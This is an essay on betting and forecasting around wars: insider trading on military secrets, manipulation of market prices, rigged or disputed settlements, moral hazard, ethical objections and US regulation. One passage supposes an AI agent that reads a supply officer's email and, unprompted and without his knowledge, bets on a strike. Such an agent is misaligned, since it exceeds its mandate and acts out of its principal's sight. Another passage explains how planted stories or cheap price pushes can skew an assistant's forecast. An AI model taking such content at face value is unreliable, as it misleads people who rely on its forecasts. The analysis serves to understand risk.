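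A one-page memo from US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 20 October 2026, bans troops from using non-public information on prediction markets, whether or not it is classified. Violators risk administrative punishment or criminal charges under military or federal law. "Our enemies watch movements in these markets," he wrote. *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information* (Stassis, 2026) summarises his warning that foreign intelligence services could use the bets to anticipate American movements, targets and timing. He also argued that money can distort judgement. A supply officer who has bet on a strike date has a reason to want the strike to happen then, even if the troops aren't ready.

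The Office of Congressman Eugene Vindman's *Vindman Leads Bipartisan Effort* describes a letter in which some members of Congress had urged Hegseth to ban service members from betting on national security events altogether. Hegseth's memo lets a soldier bet on a war using only public news, but his own reasons support the wider ban. An observer can't tell whether a soldier's bet is based on a secret, and a soldier who bets on public news still has money on the outcome.

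### What an AI assistant could add

Insiders can make these bets without an AI assistant, and none of the reported cases appears to have depended on one. Whether an assistant could help them depends on what it does.

Suppose an officer who knows a raid is planned for tonight wants to bet on it and asks an AI assistant how likely it is. The assistant searches the news and answers 15%. The officer has learned nothing about the raid, and the market price already shows what other people think. Refusing to answer wouldn't prevent the bet, but refusing everyone would deprive residents, aid workers and journalists of a forecast that contains no secrets.

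An assistant could give much more help to someone who has only part of a secret. Most people involved in an operation know a few details, such as a cancelled holiday or an unusual fuel delivery, and may not know what they mean. Suppose the news suggests a 10% chance of a strike this week. A soldier tells the assistant that his unit's leave has been cancelled, which happens before 80% of strikes but also in 10% of weeks without one. The chance of a strike is now about 47%:

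(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.47

If the contract still costs 10 cents, the soldier has a good reason to buy it. The assistant has turned an ambiguous clue into an estimate he can trade on, which a forecast from public sources would not have done. He has also disclosed the clue to the company that runs the assistant. The assistant usually can't check whether a clue is real, and someone may mention one for an innocent reason. For example, a soldier's wife who wants to plan for her family may say that his leave has been cancelled and ask whether he will be sent abroad. The same estimate could be used for a bet.

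An assistant may also pass on inside information that nobody has told it directly. If an insider's buying pushes a market price from 10 to 30 cents and the assistant finds that price online, it may tell users the chance is about 30%. The insider learns nothing, but other users may get a more accurate forecast. The information was already public, so the assistant hasn't leaked it, though it has spread it further.

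Some AI tools deliberately look for insiders. The Collective reports that certain bots detect patterns of possible insider trading and alert their users to bet on the same side. Kendler-Kretsch describes an "explosion of tools" like these, some free and some sold by subscription. They mainly help people who have no inside information. They could also help an insider, because users who copy the bet push up its price and let the insider sell at a profit before the attack. But they also draw attention to the bet, which makes it easier for a foreign government to notice.

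If an insider who already knows about the raid tells an AI agent to place a bet, the agent adds no information and saves only a few minutes of work. But the agent carries out the trade, whereas a forecast leaves the insider to decide whether to trade.

The risk is greater if the agent chooses its own bets and can read the user's messages. An agent connected to a supply officer's email and Polymarket account might read about an unannounced shipment, treat it as evidence and buy a contract on a strike. It would have traded on a military secret without the officer asking it to or knowing that it had.

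## Can a forecast, or the event itself, be manipulated?

Traders who have no military secrets can still try to win by moving the price, influencing the ruling on what happened, or causing the event themselves. People have deliberately moved prices, and bettors have threatened to ruin and even kill a journalist whose report was keeping them from a payout. Causing an attack to win a bet would be far worse, and the temptation to do it varies enormously between contracts. AI assistants are another target, because someone who can't move a large market may still be able to influence the answers an assistant gives its users.

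### False prices

On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. The contract traded on TradeSports, an exchange that had earlier taken bets on Saddam Hussein's removal. TradeSports said a single investor's trades had caused the fall. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) used the exchange's records to show that the effect was statistically undetectable three minutes after the selling stopped. An attack the month before had cut the price by 13 points, and that effect took about 45 minutes to fade.

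Rhode and Strumpf found the same pattern in other election markets. In New York between 1880 and 1944, party operatives bet openly on their own candidates, and prices returned to near their earlier level within days. In 2000 the two economists made random bets worth about 2% of all trading on the Iowa Electronic Markets, and prices usually recovered within a few hours.

Manipulated prices recover because other traders can profit by correcting them. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 10% and a manipulator pushes the price to 30 cents. Anyone who sells at 30 cents can expect to make 20 cents per contract, so it may be worth spending a week studying the country's army to check that 10% is about right. Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this mathematically in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In their model, the other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. The less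 predictable that target is, the more a well-informed trader can earn, so more traders pay to become informed, and the average price can be more accurate than it would be without the manipulator.

Hanson and Oprea had already tested manipulation in the laboratory with the economist David Porter. Some of their traders had a financial reason to push the price up and made offers that were too high. The other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were no less accurate.

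That defence works only if some traders know the price is wrong and have enough money to correct it. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could destroy the information in a laboratory market's prices and mislead people who used those prices to make forecasts. A government planning a surprise attack is more like those manipulators than a gambler is. It could afford to lose millions of dollars keeping down the price of contracts that pay out if the attack happens, and few outsiders would know enough to bet against it.

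Small distortions in quiet markets also last much longer than the election studies suggest. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 markets on Manifold into three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group, pushed it down by five in another and left the rest alone. The subjects included the conflicts in Gaza and Ukraine. If other traders had fully corrected the false prices, the gap between the raised and lowered markets would have disappeared:

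| Time after the trades | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Manifold users traded a play currency that they could turn into donations to charity, and none of these pushes cost more than $2 at the exchange rate of the time. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could withdraw their winnings as cash. They moved each price by four points, which cost $15.72 on average. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, but a gap remained on each of the six days for which they had full data.

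The two sets of results are compatible. A presidential election attracts thousands of traders who already have an opinion, and a 44-point collapse without any news is obviously wrong. The average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders, and a five-point change left a price that still looked reasonable. Busier markets did recover faster, with 37% of the distortion disappearing within a week in the quarter with the most traders, compared with 25% overall. A contract on a coup in a small country is likely to resemble the quiet markets. But the experiment included few markets with prices near 0% or 100%, so it is weak evidence of how long a price would stay at 7% if someone had pushed it up from an accurate 2%.

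A manipulator may need to distort the price only briefly. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the October 2004 attack cost about $20,000 and note that it received wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000. A brief false spike in the price of a contract on a war could likewise produce headlines that people keep sharing after the price recovers.

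*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found in experiments that people making decisions gave prices too little weight when they suspected manipulation, even if there was none. Someone who wants officials to ignore an accurate warning could therefore spread a rumour that the price had been manipulated, without manipulating the market.

### Rewriting what happened

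In November 2025, Polymarket offered a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. The site decided the outcome using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance just before the contract settled, and that the advance then vanished. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, traders had put $1.3 million into the market and some stood to profit by up to 33,000%. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when the article appeared.

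The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms and apologises for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but doesn't mention betting. It dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November in US Eastern time, at least half a day later than 404 Media does. On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher. The evidence for a corrupt motive is the edit's suspicious timing. None of these accounts shows that whoever edited the map had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

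ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps to settle bets. It can't easily stop them, and the bets give strangers a reason to bribe or pressure its staff.

Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, faced this kind of pressure in March 2026. On 10 March he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, injuring nobody. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile didn't count under the contract's rules. Fabian (2026) describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*. Strangers emailed to ask him to change "missile" to "interceptor debris". Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading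 Fabian to change the report. Then a man calling himself Haim sent messages that mentioned Fabian's parents and neighbourhood, said the report would cost bettors $900,000, and gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

Fabian went to the police and did not change his report, though he told an interviewer that the threats had made him at least consider changing it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Because nobody was hurt, few reporters would have thought the difference between a missile and its debris worth much trouble, and one with less experience or support might have changed the report to end the harassment.

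Bettors can also dispute a ruling when the facts are public. On 7 April 2026, President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire with Iran. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that traders had bet more than $170 million on a ceasefire. The contract required a "publicly announced and mutually agreed halt in direct military engagement", according to Gizmodo's *Trump's Botched Iran 'Ceasefire' Puts Polymarket Bettors in a Bind* (2026). But there was reportedly no formal written agreement, and Kuwait said that Iran had attacked its power stations since the announcement. *Inside info* (Sweet and Keller, 2026) reports that Polymarket marked the contract as disputed, which left some winners waiting for their money. There was no sign that anyone had tampered with the evidence; the dispute arose because the contract's wording didn't cover a ceasefire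 that leaders announced before the shooting stopped.

A larger dispute followed in June, after traders had bet about $177 million on whether the two countries would reach a permanent peace agreement by the 15th. Their memorandum declared a "permanent end of military operations" but also gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains that Polymarket sends disputed contracts to a separate system called UMA, where owners of UMA's cryptocurrency get one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. Voters chose "yes", although Trump didn't sign the memorandum until 17 June.

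Omer Aganihu, a bettor who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and found that seven of the 565 participants held 50.3% of the voting power. All seven voted "yes". Aganihu also linked at least three accounts that had bet on "yes" to accounts that voted for it. He is not a neutral source, but Bloomberg had separately found that nine accounts controlled more than half of the tokens used in such votes, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*.

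UMA's penalty is meant to keep voters honest, since a voter who expects everyone else to tell the truth does best by telling it too. But if a small voter expects a few large holders to choose "yes", it is more profitable to vote "yes" regardless of what happened. The June vote wasn't necessarily corrupt, because the memorandum's wording also gave honest voters some reason to choose "yes".

Rulings like this also affect people who never bet. While a dispute lasts, the price measures the chance of a favourable ruling, so an outsider could mistake a price of 95 cents for strong evidence that a war is over. A wrong ruling distorts forecasters' records too. Someone who had given a permanent peace agreement by 15 June a 5% chance would get a Brier score of 0.90 on that question, close to the worst possible, even though Iran and the United States resumed attacks on each other soon afterwards. ForecastBench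 takes some of its questions from Polymarket, so bad rulings could also affect the scores of AI systems.

### Causing the event

Economists use the term moral hazard for the temptation to allow or cause a loss because someone else will pay for it. In a prediction market, the people who pay are the traders on the other side. At 10 cents a contract, $1,000 buys 10,000 contracts, which return $10,000 if the event happens, a profit of $9,000. A bettor who can make the event more likely gains, on average:

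(p′ − p) × stake / price

Here p is the probability of the event if the bettor does nothing, and p′ is the probability if the bettor interferes. For someone who bet $1,000 on an attack at odds implying a 10% chance, raising the probability from p = 10% to p′ = 60% would be worth $5,000 on average. If money were all that mattered to them, they would do it whenever the cost, including a dollar value for the risk of prison or death, was less than $5,000.

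People who bet against the attack have a reason to prevent it, but per dollar staked it is weaker than the other side's reason to cause it. At 90 cents a contract, $1,000 bet against the attack buys about 1,111 contracts, so preventing an otherwise certain attack would be worth about $1,111. For someone who bet $1,000 on the attack at 10 cents a contract, causing one that wouldn't otherwise happen would be worth $10,000. The gap is larger for rarer events.

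The stakes can be much higher than $1,000. Sweet and Keller describe an account that bet about $72,000 on the April ceasefire at an average of 8.8 cents per contract, enough for roughly 818,000 contracts that would each be worth $1 if the answer was "yes". The owner sold for a profit of $200,000, but would have made about $746,000 by holding the contracts until a favourable ruling. Few contracts on violence attract enough money for a bet that size, because a bettor can win only what other traders are willing to risk.

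Even $746,000 is trivial next to the cost of a war. A government that starts one spends billions of dollars and may lose power, and its leaders have far more at stake than a bet. A coup is cheaper but needs many people. If a hundred soldiers shared the money, each would get about $7,500 for risking execution, and a successful plotter would control the national budget anyway. The bet might slightly help an existing plot, but it would be a poor reason to start one.

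A single killing is different because one person can carry it out and keep all the money. The contract doesn't have to mention killing. Traders bet more than $115 million on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes them arguing over when he had died. The attackers in that case were governments at war, but the same kind of contract on a less protected person could reward a lone gunman.

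The danger is greatest when a small act by one person can decide the bet. One rocket can settle a contract on whether an armed group will attack on a particular day, and the person who fires it may have dozens more and orders to use them at some point. An officer who can delay a planned strike from Saturday to Sunday could decide a contract that costs 10 cents without causing an extra attack, and might never arouse suspicion. The fate of a few stranded airmen can likewise depend on whoever finds them first. In April 2026 Polymarket removed a market on American pilots shot down in Iran and said it should never have posted it (Rogelberg 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*).

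Banning such contracts would do little to remove the financial incentive to start a war, since the oil market would still offer the larger profits that Looney described. Gizmodo cites a Reuters report that investors bet over $950 million on a fall in oil prices hours before the April ceasefire announcement. But what happens to one pilot or a crossroads in Myrnohrad won't move oil prices much, so only a specialised contract would let a stranger make a fortune from such a small event.

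None of the cases described here involves an attack carried out to win a bet. The soldiers charged in the United States and Israel are accused of betting on operations that their governments had already planned. The threats against Fabian come closest, since the people behind them were apparently willing to make a man fear for his life to win a payout. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, told Responsible Statecraft that a bettor could pay someone to "incite or escalate a conflict". Her prediction is reasonable for contracts that a single act can settle.

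An assistant's forecast doesn't give anyone a financial reason to cause the event. If an assistant puts the chance of an assassination at 2% and people can also bet on it in a prediction market, the danger comes from the betting and would exist whether or not the assistant answered.

### Manipulating an assistant's answer

An assistant that searches the web can repeat a lie that someone has planted there. The disputes over Polymarket rulings produced two examples of what it might find. For one night, a respected map showed a Russian advance that its publisher later withdrew. When bettors spread the forged email from Fabian, other users began asking him whether the missile had really been intercepted. An assistant that searched at the wrong moment could have taken either as fact and changed its forecast.

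A false report becomes more persuasive when other outlets copy it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant puts the chance of an attack this week at 5%. It then finds three articles saying that an embassy is evacuating its staff, and such a report is three times as likely to appear before an attack as in a quiet week. If the articles are independent, they raise the chance to about 59%. If two of them copied the third, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the chance is about 14%. If the original was planted, the chance is still 5%. An assistant that counts articles without tracing their sources could turn one false post into a forecast that an attack is more likely than not. Copies of a falsely reassuring report could likewise make the forecast too low, and persuade a family to stay in a city they ought to leave.

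None of the studies of AI conflict forecasting described earlier planted false stories to see how far a model's probability would move. The leakage in the Iran study is indirect evidence that models are vulnerable, because Claude didn't detect that some of its news apparently came from after the forecast date. A model that misses this may also miss a false report, though a current assistant with good search tools may check its sources more carefully.

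An easier way to manipulate a forecast is to move the market prices behind it. Many AI forecasters rely heavily on these prices, and Rasooly and Rozzi found in experiments that a few dollars can shift the price in a market with little trading for weeks. Someone who pushed a contract on unrest from 5 to 10 cents might then reach thousands of people who have never visited a prediction market, because their assistant told them the chance was "about 10%". The assistant would be using a real price, but wrongly treating it as the view of a well-informed crowd when it may reflect one person's small bet.

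Assistants that copy market prices could also make false prices last longer. In the Manifold experiment, prices recovered by 47% within a week when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, compared with 23% when it didn't. The difference could be chance, but it makes sense, since an outside estimate helps traders see that a price is wrong. If traders consult an assistant whose estimate came from the market, it will match the false price and give them less reason to correct it.

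A campaigner, a propagandist or a trader who already holds contracts may want a forecast only so that they can publish "AI gives 60% chance of war". The simplest method is to collect several answers and publish the one that suits them. The models in the Iran study disagreed widely about the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons, so a person who wanted an alarming headline could quote only the highest answer. One model's answers would also vary somewhat if it were asked the same question many times, and readers of a screenshot can't see the answers that its author left out.

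A user can get a much higher number by asking a leading question, even if the assistant reasons correctly. Suppose a user asks how likely war is if one country mobilises its army and its neighbour closes the border, and the assistant says 60%. If there is only a 5% chance that both will happen, that route to war adds just 3 percentage points to the overall risk. But the user can quote the 60% without the conditions, making it look like the AI company's forecast of the overall risk.

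## Is it wrong to forecast or bet on deaths?

Suppose two people ask an AI assistant how likely it is that fighting will reach a certain city in the next three months. One lives there and is deciding whether to take her children away. The other lives abroad and wants to bet $1,000 on it. The assistant tells both 5%. The best-known moral objections are to gaining from other people's deaths, so they apply to the bettor and hardly at all to the resident. A few objections apply to the forecast itself, whoever asks for it.

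### Gaining from other people's deaths

In 1765, someone brought 800 German refugees to England and abandoned them outside London without food or shelter. Speculators at Lloyd's, the coffeehouse where London's insurers did business, bet on how many would die within a week. The political philosopher Sandel (2013), in *The Moral Economy of Speculation*, points out that ordinary economic reasoning gives no grounds for objecting. Both sides agreed to the bets, and the refugees were no worse off because of them. He thinks the bets were wrong all the same, and his argument has three steps:

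1. Someone who bets on a death gains if it happens, and so has a reason to hope for it.
2. People who get used to such hopes become indifferent to suffering, and a society that accepts the practice becomes coarser.
3. Only a practice that does enough good can justify that cost.

Investors who bought life insurance policies from people with AIDS in the 1980s and 1990s made more money the sooner the sellers died. An investor might pay a dying man $50,000 for a policy worth $100,000. If the man died within a year, the investor roughly doubled his money, but if the man lived for two years, the yearly return fell by half. When new drugs began to keep patients alive, one executive complained that longer lives "play havoc with your returns". Sandel doesn't condemn this trade outright, because it gave dying people money they needed. He is harsher about "death pools", in which players pay $15 to guess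 which celebrities will die that year and the winner gets $3,000, because they have no benefit to offset the harm. He also weighed benefit against harm in the case of the Pentagon's cancelled market, conceding that people might reasonably want it if it really saved lives.

At 5 cents a contract, the bettor abroad would make $19,000 if fighting reached the city, but that doesn't prove he wants it to. Boyd (2026), a philosopher, notes in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?* that someone can bet on a bad hurricane season because they expect one, without wishing for it. Boyd finds this excuse less convincing when the event directly causes death, as a nuclear war would. The excuse is also weak for the bettor abroad, who gets paid only if the shelling starts.

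The second step is a psychological claim that Sandel supports with history and examples instead of measurements of how bettors change. Critics reply that if betting on bad events corrupts people, managing a pension fund should too, since some shares rise when other people suffer. Companies that sell annuities, which pay an income until the customer dies, also gain from early deaths. The worry is more plausible for someone who checks casualty reports every morning to see how a bet is doing than for someone who looks at a pension statement once a year.

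The resident could bet on the war too, and Sandel's argument would not apply to her bet. If she spent $500 on the same contracts, she would receive $10,000 if fighting broke out, perhaps enough to rent a home elsewhere for several months. She would still much prefer peace. Sandel defends bets like this, such as a farmer's contract to sell wheat in advance in case the price collapses. The British Parliament made a similar distinction in 1774, when it banned people from insuring strangers' lives and required an "insurable interest" in the person's survival. An equivalent rule for war contracts would allow the resident to bet but not the stranger. But someone has to take the other side of her bet, and that person will probably be a speculator who profits if there is peace.

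### Trades that most people find repugnant

*Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) discusses trades that buyers and sellers want to make but other people want to stop. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60% to 40% to ban restaurants from serving horse meat. Voters didn't want anyone to eat it, but the law did little for horses, because people could apparently still sell their meat as pet food.

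Roth describes repugnance without defending it, but his examples suggest a moral argument that a community may forbid a trade that deeply offends most people, even if everyone involved agrees and nobody else suffers any other harm. France's highest administrative court reasoned similarly in 1995 when it upheld bans on dwarf tossing because the sport was an affront to human dignity. The man who had challenged the bans wanted to keep his job as the person thrown, and argued that dignity consisted in having a job. A UN committee sided with France. In Roth's reading, the committee treated dignity as a public good that the sport reduced for everyone. By the same reasoning, people who bet on a war could lower others' respect for the lives of those caught up in it, even if those caught up in it never heard about the bets.

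This argument relies on disgust, which is an unreliable guide. Philosophy Talk's *Repugnant Markets* argues that people wrongly tolerated slave markets for centuries and wrongly saw life insurance as an insult to human life. People also disagree about what is repugnant. The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), an interview with Roth about "morally contested markets", opens with medical help in dying, which some people consider murder and a few countries allow. Widespread repugnance may give a democracy a reason to ban a trade, but it doesn't show that the trade is wrong.

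Most Americans seem to object to betting on war. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), a majority wanted bets on wars and terrorist acts to be illegal. The poll was taken a few weeks after prosecutors charged a US soldier with betting on Maduro's capture, which may have hardened opinion. Fewer people objected to bets on sports or elections. According to Blockport's *Americans Oppose Election Prediction Markets, Poll Finds*, which covers the same survey, 53% wanted sports contracts to be legal and 23% wanted them to be illegal. For election contracts, 30% wanted them to be legal and 44% illegal.

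Other polls had similar results. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* reports that in March 2026, likely voters opposed allowing bets on government actions, 59% to 28%. The question covered everything from politicians' speeches to military strikes, so it doesn't show how many objected to bets on war. Navigator Research's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* found 67% to 18% support for banning people with inside information from betting on government actions such as war. But a pollster quoted by Semafor said that voters of both parties reject an outright ban on prediction markets. Many people apparently want to restrict what others can bet on without closing the markets.

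All these questions were about betting, so they don't show what people think of an AI assistant that estimates the risk of war. Someone who would ban such bets may still want to know how likely a war is.

### Using victims to make money or pass the time

Senator Chris Murphy has said that people "shouldn't be rooting for people to die because they placed a bet." Boyd notes that this can't be the whole objection, because betting that people will survive also seems distasteful. Polymarket let people bet on which day rescuers would reach the American airmen shot down in Iran, so every bettor could have been hoping for a rescue. Congressman Seth Moulton, a former Marine, was still disgusted and wrote, in a post quoted by Rogelberg, "They could be your neighbor, a friend, a family member."

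Boyd looks for an explanation in Immanuel Kant, who held that it is wrong to use people merely as a means to an end. On this view, the bet is wrong whichever side the bettor takes, because he uses the airmen's danger to make money. Boyd admits that the same reasoning would condemn a bet on a basketball game, which also uses the players to make money. He therefore settles on the narrower objection that someone who bets on whether people will die is being callous, because he treats their lives as valuable only if he can profit from them.

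Betting on war can be callous even when the profit is small. Some people do it largely for fun, and the markets encourage this by offering bets on war alongside bets on celebrity gossip. The New York Times' *We Shouldn't Want a World Run by Prediction Markets* describes contracts on how many countries Israel will attack that month and on whether the YouTuber MrBeast will be a presidential nominee. Vicente and Rodríguez Nuesch complain in *Betting on War* that people used to fear war or protest against it, and now they also bet on it.

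This objection is persuasive about some bettors, but it depends on their attitude. The resident who bets on war to pay for her family's escape is not callous, while someone who follows a distant war out of idle curiosity may be callous even without betting on it.

### Insurers, planners and people in danger

Respectable institutions also forecast deaths. Life insurers calculate how many of their customers will die each year, and military planners estimate casualties to prepare enough hospital beds. Defenders of prediction markets can fairly ask why a market price on the chance of war is any worse.

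The comparison with life insurance supports forecasting much better than it supports betting. A life insurer makes more money when its customers live longer, and customers hope their families won't need to collect. Insurance becomes disturbing when those incentives change. From the 1980s, many American companies bought policies on the lives of ordinary workers, usually without the workers' knowledge. When Michael Rice, an assistant manager at Walmart, died after helping a customer carry a television, a policy paid about $300,000 to Walmart and nothing to his wife and children. Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes warned in 1911 that insuring a stranger's life gives the buyer "a sinister counter interest" in the death. There are practical dangers too. In *Betting on risk changes the world*, Harford (2026) recalls a man in Florida who lost a foot after insuring himself with several dozen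 companies.

A better defence of war markets is that people in danger want the information. In a note quoted in The Daily Beast's *Polymarket Defends Profiting Off War as Suspicious Accounts Win Big*, Polymarket said that people affected by the attacks on Iran had asked it dozens of questions, and claimed that markets could answer them in ways that television news could not. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has said that people in the Middle East told him they checked Polymarket's prices to decide whether to sleep near a bomb shelter. *The Pope Tried to Ban Prediction Markets in 1591* (Chan-Wei, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that betting exchanges "provide public intelligence" and that suppressing them is a mistake.

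Polymarket is not a neutral source, but the need it describes is real. If the defence is right, the bettor abroad helps the resident whatever his motives, because his trades make the price she relies on more accurate. Even on Sandel's terms, saving a life could outweigh some damage to the bettor's character.

The defence works only if the market price gives the resident a better forecast than she could get without anyone betting, which is doubtful. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, unpaid forecasters on Metaculus did about as well as traders with real money. Market prices are also least reliable for risks of a few percent, the range in which she has to decide. An AI assistant could give her another forecast, but if it copies the number from Polymarket, that forecast still depends on the betting.

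Withholding a forecast can also harm people. If the assistant refuses to tell the resident that the risk is about 5%, she may stay because she heard nothing alarming. The bettor loses little from a refusal because he can already see the market price.

### What remains when nobody bets

Sandel's argument fails at its first step if there is no bet. The resident gains nothing if war comes, and neither does the assistant. The company that runs the assistant may get more users during a war, as newspapers get more readers, but that is a much weaker incentive than a contract that pays only if fighting starts. The argument therefore gives no reason to refuse the resident, though it still applies to the man who uses the forecast to bet, and helping him may be wrong if the bet is wrong.

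Most of the repugnance should disappear too when a forecast involves no betting. Roth observes that people often admire an act when it is free and condemn it when money is involved. They praise someone who donates a kidney, but most countries forbid selling one. Likewise, it is kind to warn a neighbour about a danger but not to sell bets on it. However, laws sometimes target sales only because sales are easier to police. When California's voters banned horse meat in restaurants, Roth notes, they weren't trying to protect people's right to eat it at home. Similarly, some people who object to war betting may dislike any discussion of the odds.

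The objection about callousness still applies to an assistant's tone. An assistant could tell the resident that her city is "the favourite to fall next", or entertain someone else with a ranking of the cities most likely to be bombed. Either would turn the residents' danger into a game, even with no money staked. The assistant can avoid this and still give the number. "About a 5% chance, which may be enough to justify leaving if you have somewhere safe to go" gives the resident the estimate and treats her as someone with a decision to make.

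Forecasts could also encourage fatalism even if nobody bets on them. People who hear a probability of war may come to see the war as something they can't influence, like the weather. If they then stop protesting, negotiating or planning for peace, the forecast has made the war harder to prevent. Seeing the figure change slightly every day could also make the prospect of war seem ordinary. The New York Times essay similarly criticizes prediction markets for teaching us to approach the future "not as citizens or moralists, problem solvers or advocates, but as gamblers".

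A forecast doesn't have to make people fatalistic. A 5% chance of war means that peace is very likely, which is less fatalistic than "war is coming". The assistant can also give separate forecasts for what happens if peace talks continue and if they collapse, to show that the outcome depends on what people do. Fatalism is a small danger for the resident, because she can't stop the war but can still leave. It matters more for voters, diplomats or soldiers who could affect the decision to fight.

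The objection to forecasting the death of a named person is stronger. Suppose the city's mayor is a prominent opponent of the war, and the bettor asks how likely she is to be assassinated this year. A forecast could frighten her and her family, and might draw the attention of someone looking for a target. She hasn't agreed to let strangers calculate her chances of survival. It is wrong to expose her to fear and danger just so the bettor can make money.

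Sandel says that perhaps he shouldn't care if a distant investor hopes he will die, provided the investor doesn't act on the hope or call too often to ask how he is. Public figures can't count on bettors to be that discreet. In the eighteenth century, gamblers in England bet on whether George II would come back alive from battle. The American exchange Kalshi, like Polymarket, offered a contract on Ali Khamenei's removal from power. After an air strike killed him, Kalshi told The New Republic that it doesn't let people profit from death and had reimbursed traders. The magazine's article, *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul*, replied that everyone in such a market was betting on death anyway. That exaggerates, since a leader can resign or lose a power struggle, but careful wording can't separate a ruler's fall from his death during a war.

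A user could easily threaten a mayor by sending her a forecast that she has a 4% chance of being murdered. The forecast alone is not a threat, because a threat requires someone who means to carry it out or wants her to think so. People may also have good reasons to ask about such risks. The mayor may want to know whether she needs bodyguards, and a historian may want to know how often mayors are killed in civil wars. The potential for threats is therefore a strong objection to telling a stranger a living person's individual risk of being murdered, but a weak objection to giving the base rate for people in the same office.

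These remaining problems could grow if millions of people consult the same assistant. Its flippant phrasing about a war could become a common way of talking about it, whereas a gambler's jokes reach only a few friends. If most of a country hears from the same trusted source that war is 60% likely, people who might have protested may assume that everyone else has given up. A popular assistant's estimate of the mayor's chance of dying would look more official than a stranger's guess, and people could keep repeating it for years. The size of these effects is unknown. Refusing to discuss the war at all would also do more harm if the assistant were popular, because it would turn away more of the city's families.

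## What do regulators, forecasting sites and AI companies allow now?

American regulators can ban contracts that let people bet on war, terrorism or assassination. On 4 December 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) approved a new rule for judging these contracts, and it expects to reject nearly all of them. The law that allows the bans doesn't cover forecasts that nobody can bet on, and forecasting sites and AI companies mostly set their own limits on those.

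### The 2010 law and the 2011 rule

Since 2000, an American exchange has been able to list a new contract just by certifying that it complies with the law. Trading can start the next business day. In 2010 Congress allowed the CFTC to block an event contract after it is listed if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, but only if the agency also decides that the contract is contrary to the public interest. The 2010 law therefore doesn't make a contract on war illegal in itself.

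The CFTC worded its own 2011 rule more strictly. It told exchanges not to list any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of those activities, and it left out the public-interest test. Many people read this as an outright ban. The agency now rejects that reading in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the new rule. It argues that because Congress wrote "may", it has to judge contracts case by case.

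The CFTC has little precedent for judging a contract on war. The agency describes using the 2011 rule to block contracts twice, in 2012 and 2023, and both cases concerned American elections. In the 2023 case, a federal court rejected the agency's argument that "gaming" covers any kind of betting, because every event contract would then count as gaming.

In May 2024 the agency proposed treating every contract on the listed activities as automatically contrary to the public interest. Its current chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew that plan in February 2026 and in June proposed reviewing contracts individually, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026).

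Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, asked the agency in April to ban contracts on war, military action, terrorism, elections and sports. The trading firm Susquehanna and an industry group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets, opposed blanket bans. The final rule adopts the procedure the industry wanted, but it may still give the senators almost the result they wanted on war, terrorism and assassination.

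### What counts as a contract on war

Under the final rule, a contract involves war if its payout depends on whether something happens in a war, how far it goes, or a contingency within it. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the same test for the other listed activities. The test is narrower than the 2011 wording, which also covered contracts that merely referred to a war.

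In the June proposal's examples, a contract on whether Russia will hit Kyiv with a missile or drone involves war, but one on whether oil will close above $120 a barrel doesn't. Even if a war is the most likely reason for such a price, the payout depends on a figure published by an exchange. Likewise, a contract on an Islamic State attack in Baghdad involves terrorism, but one on tighter screening at American airports doesn't.

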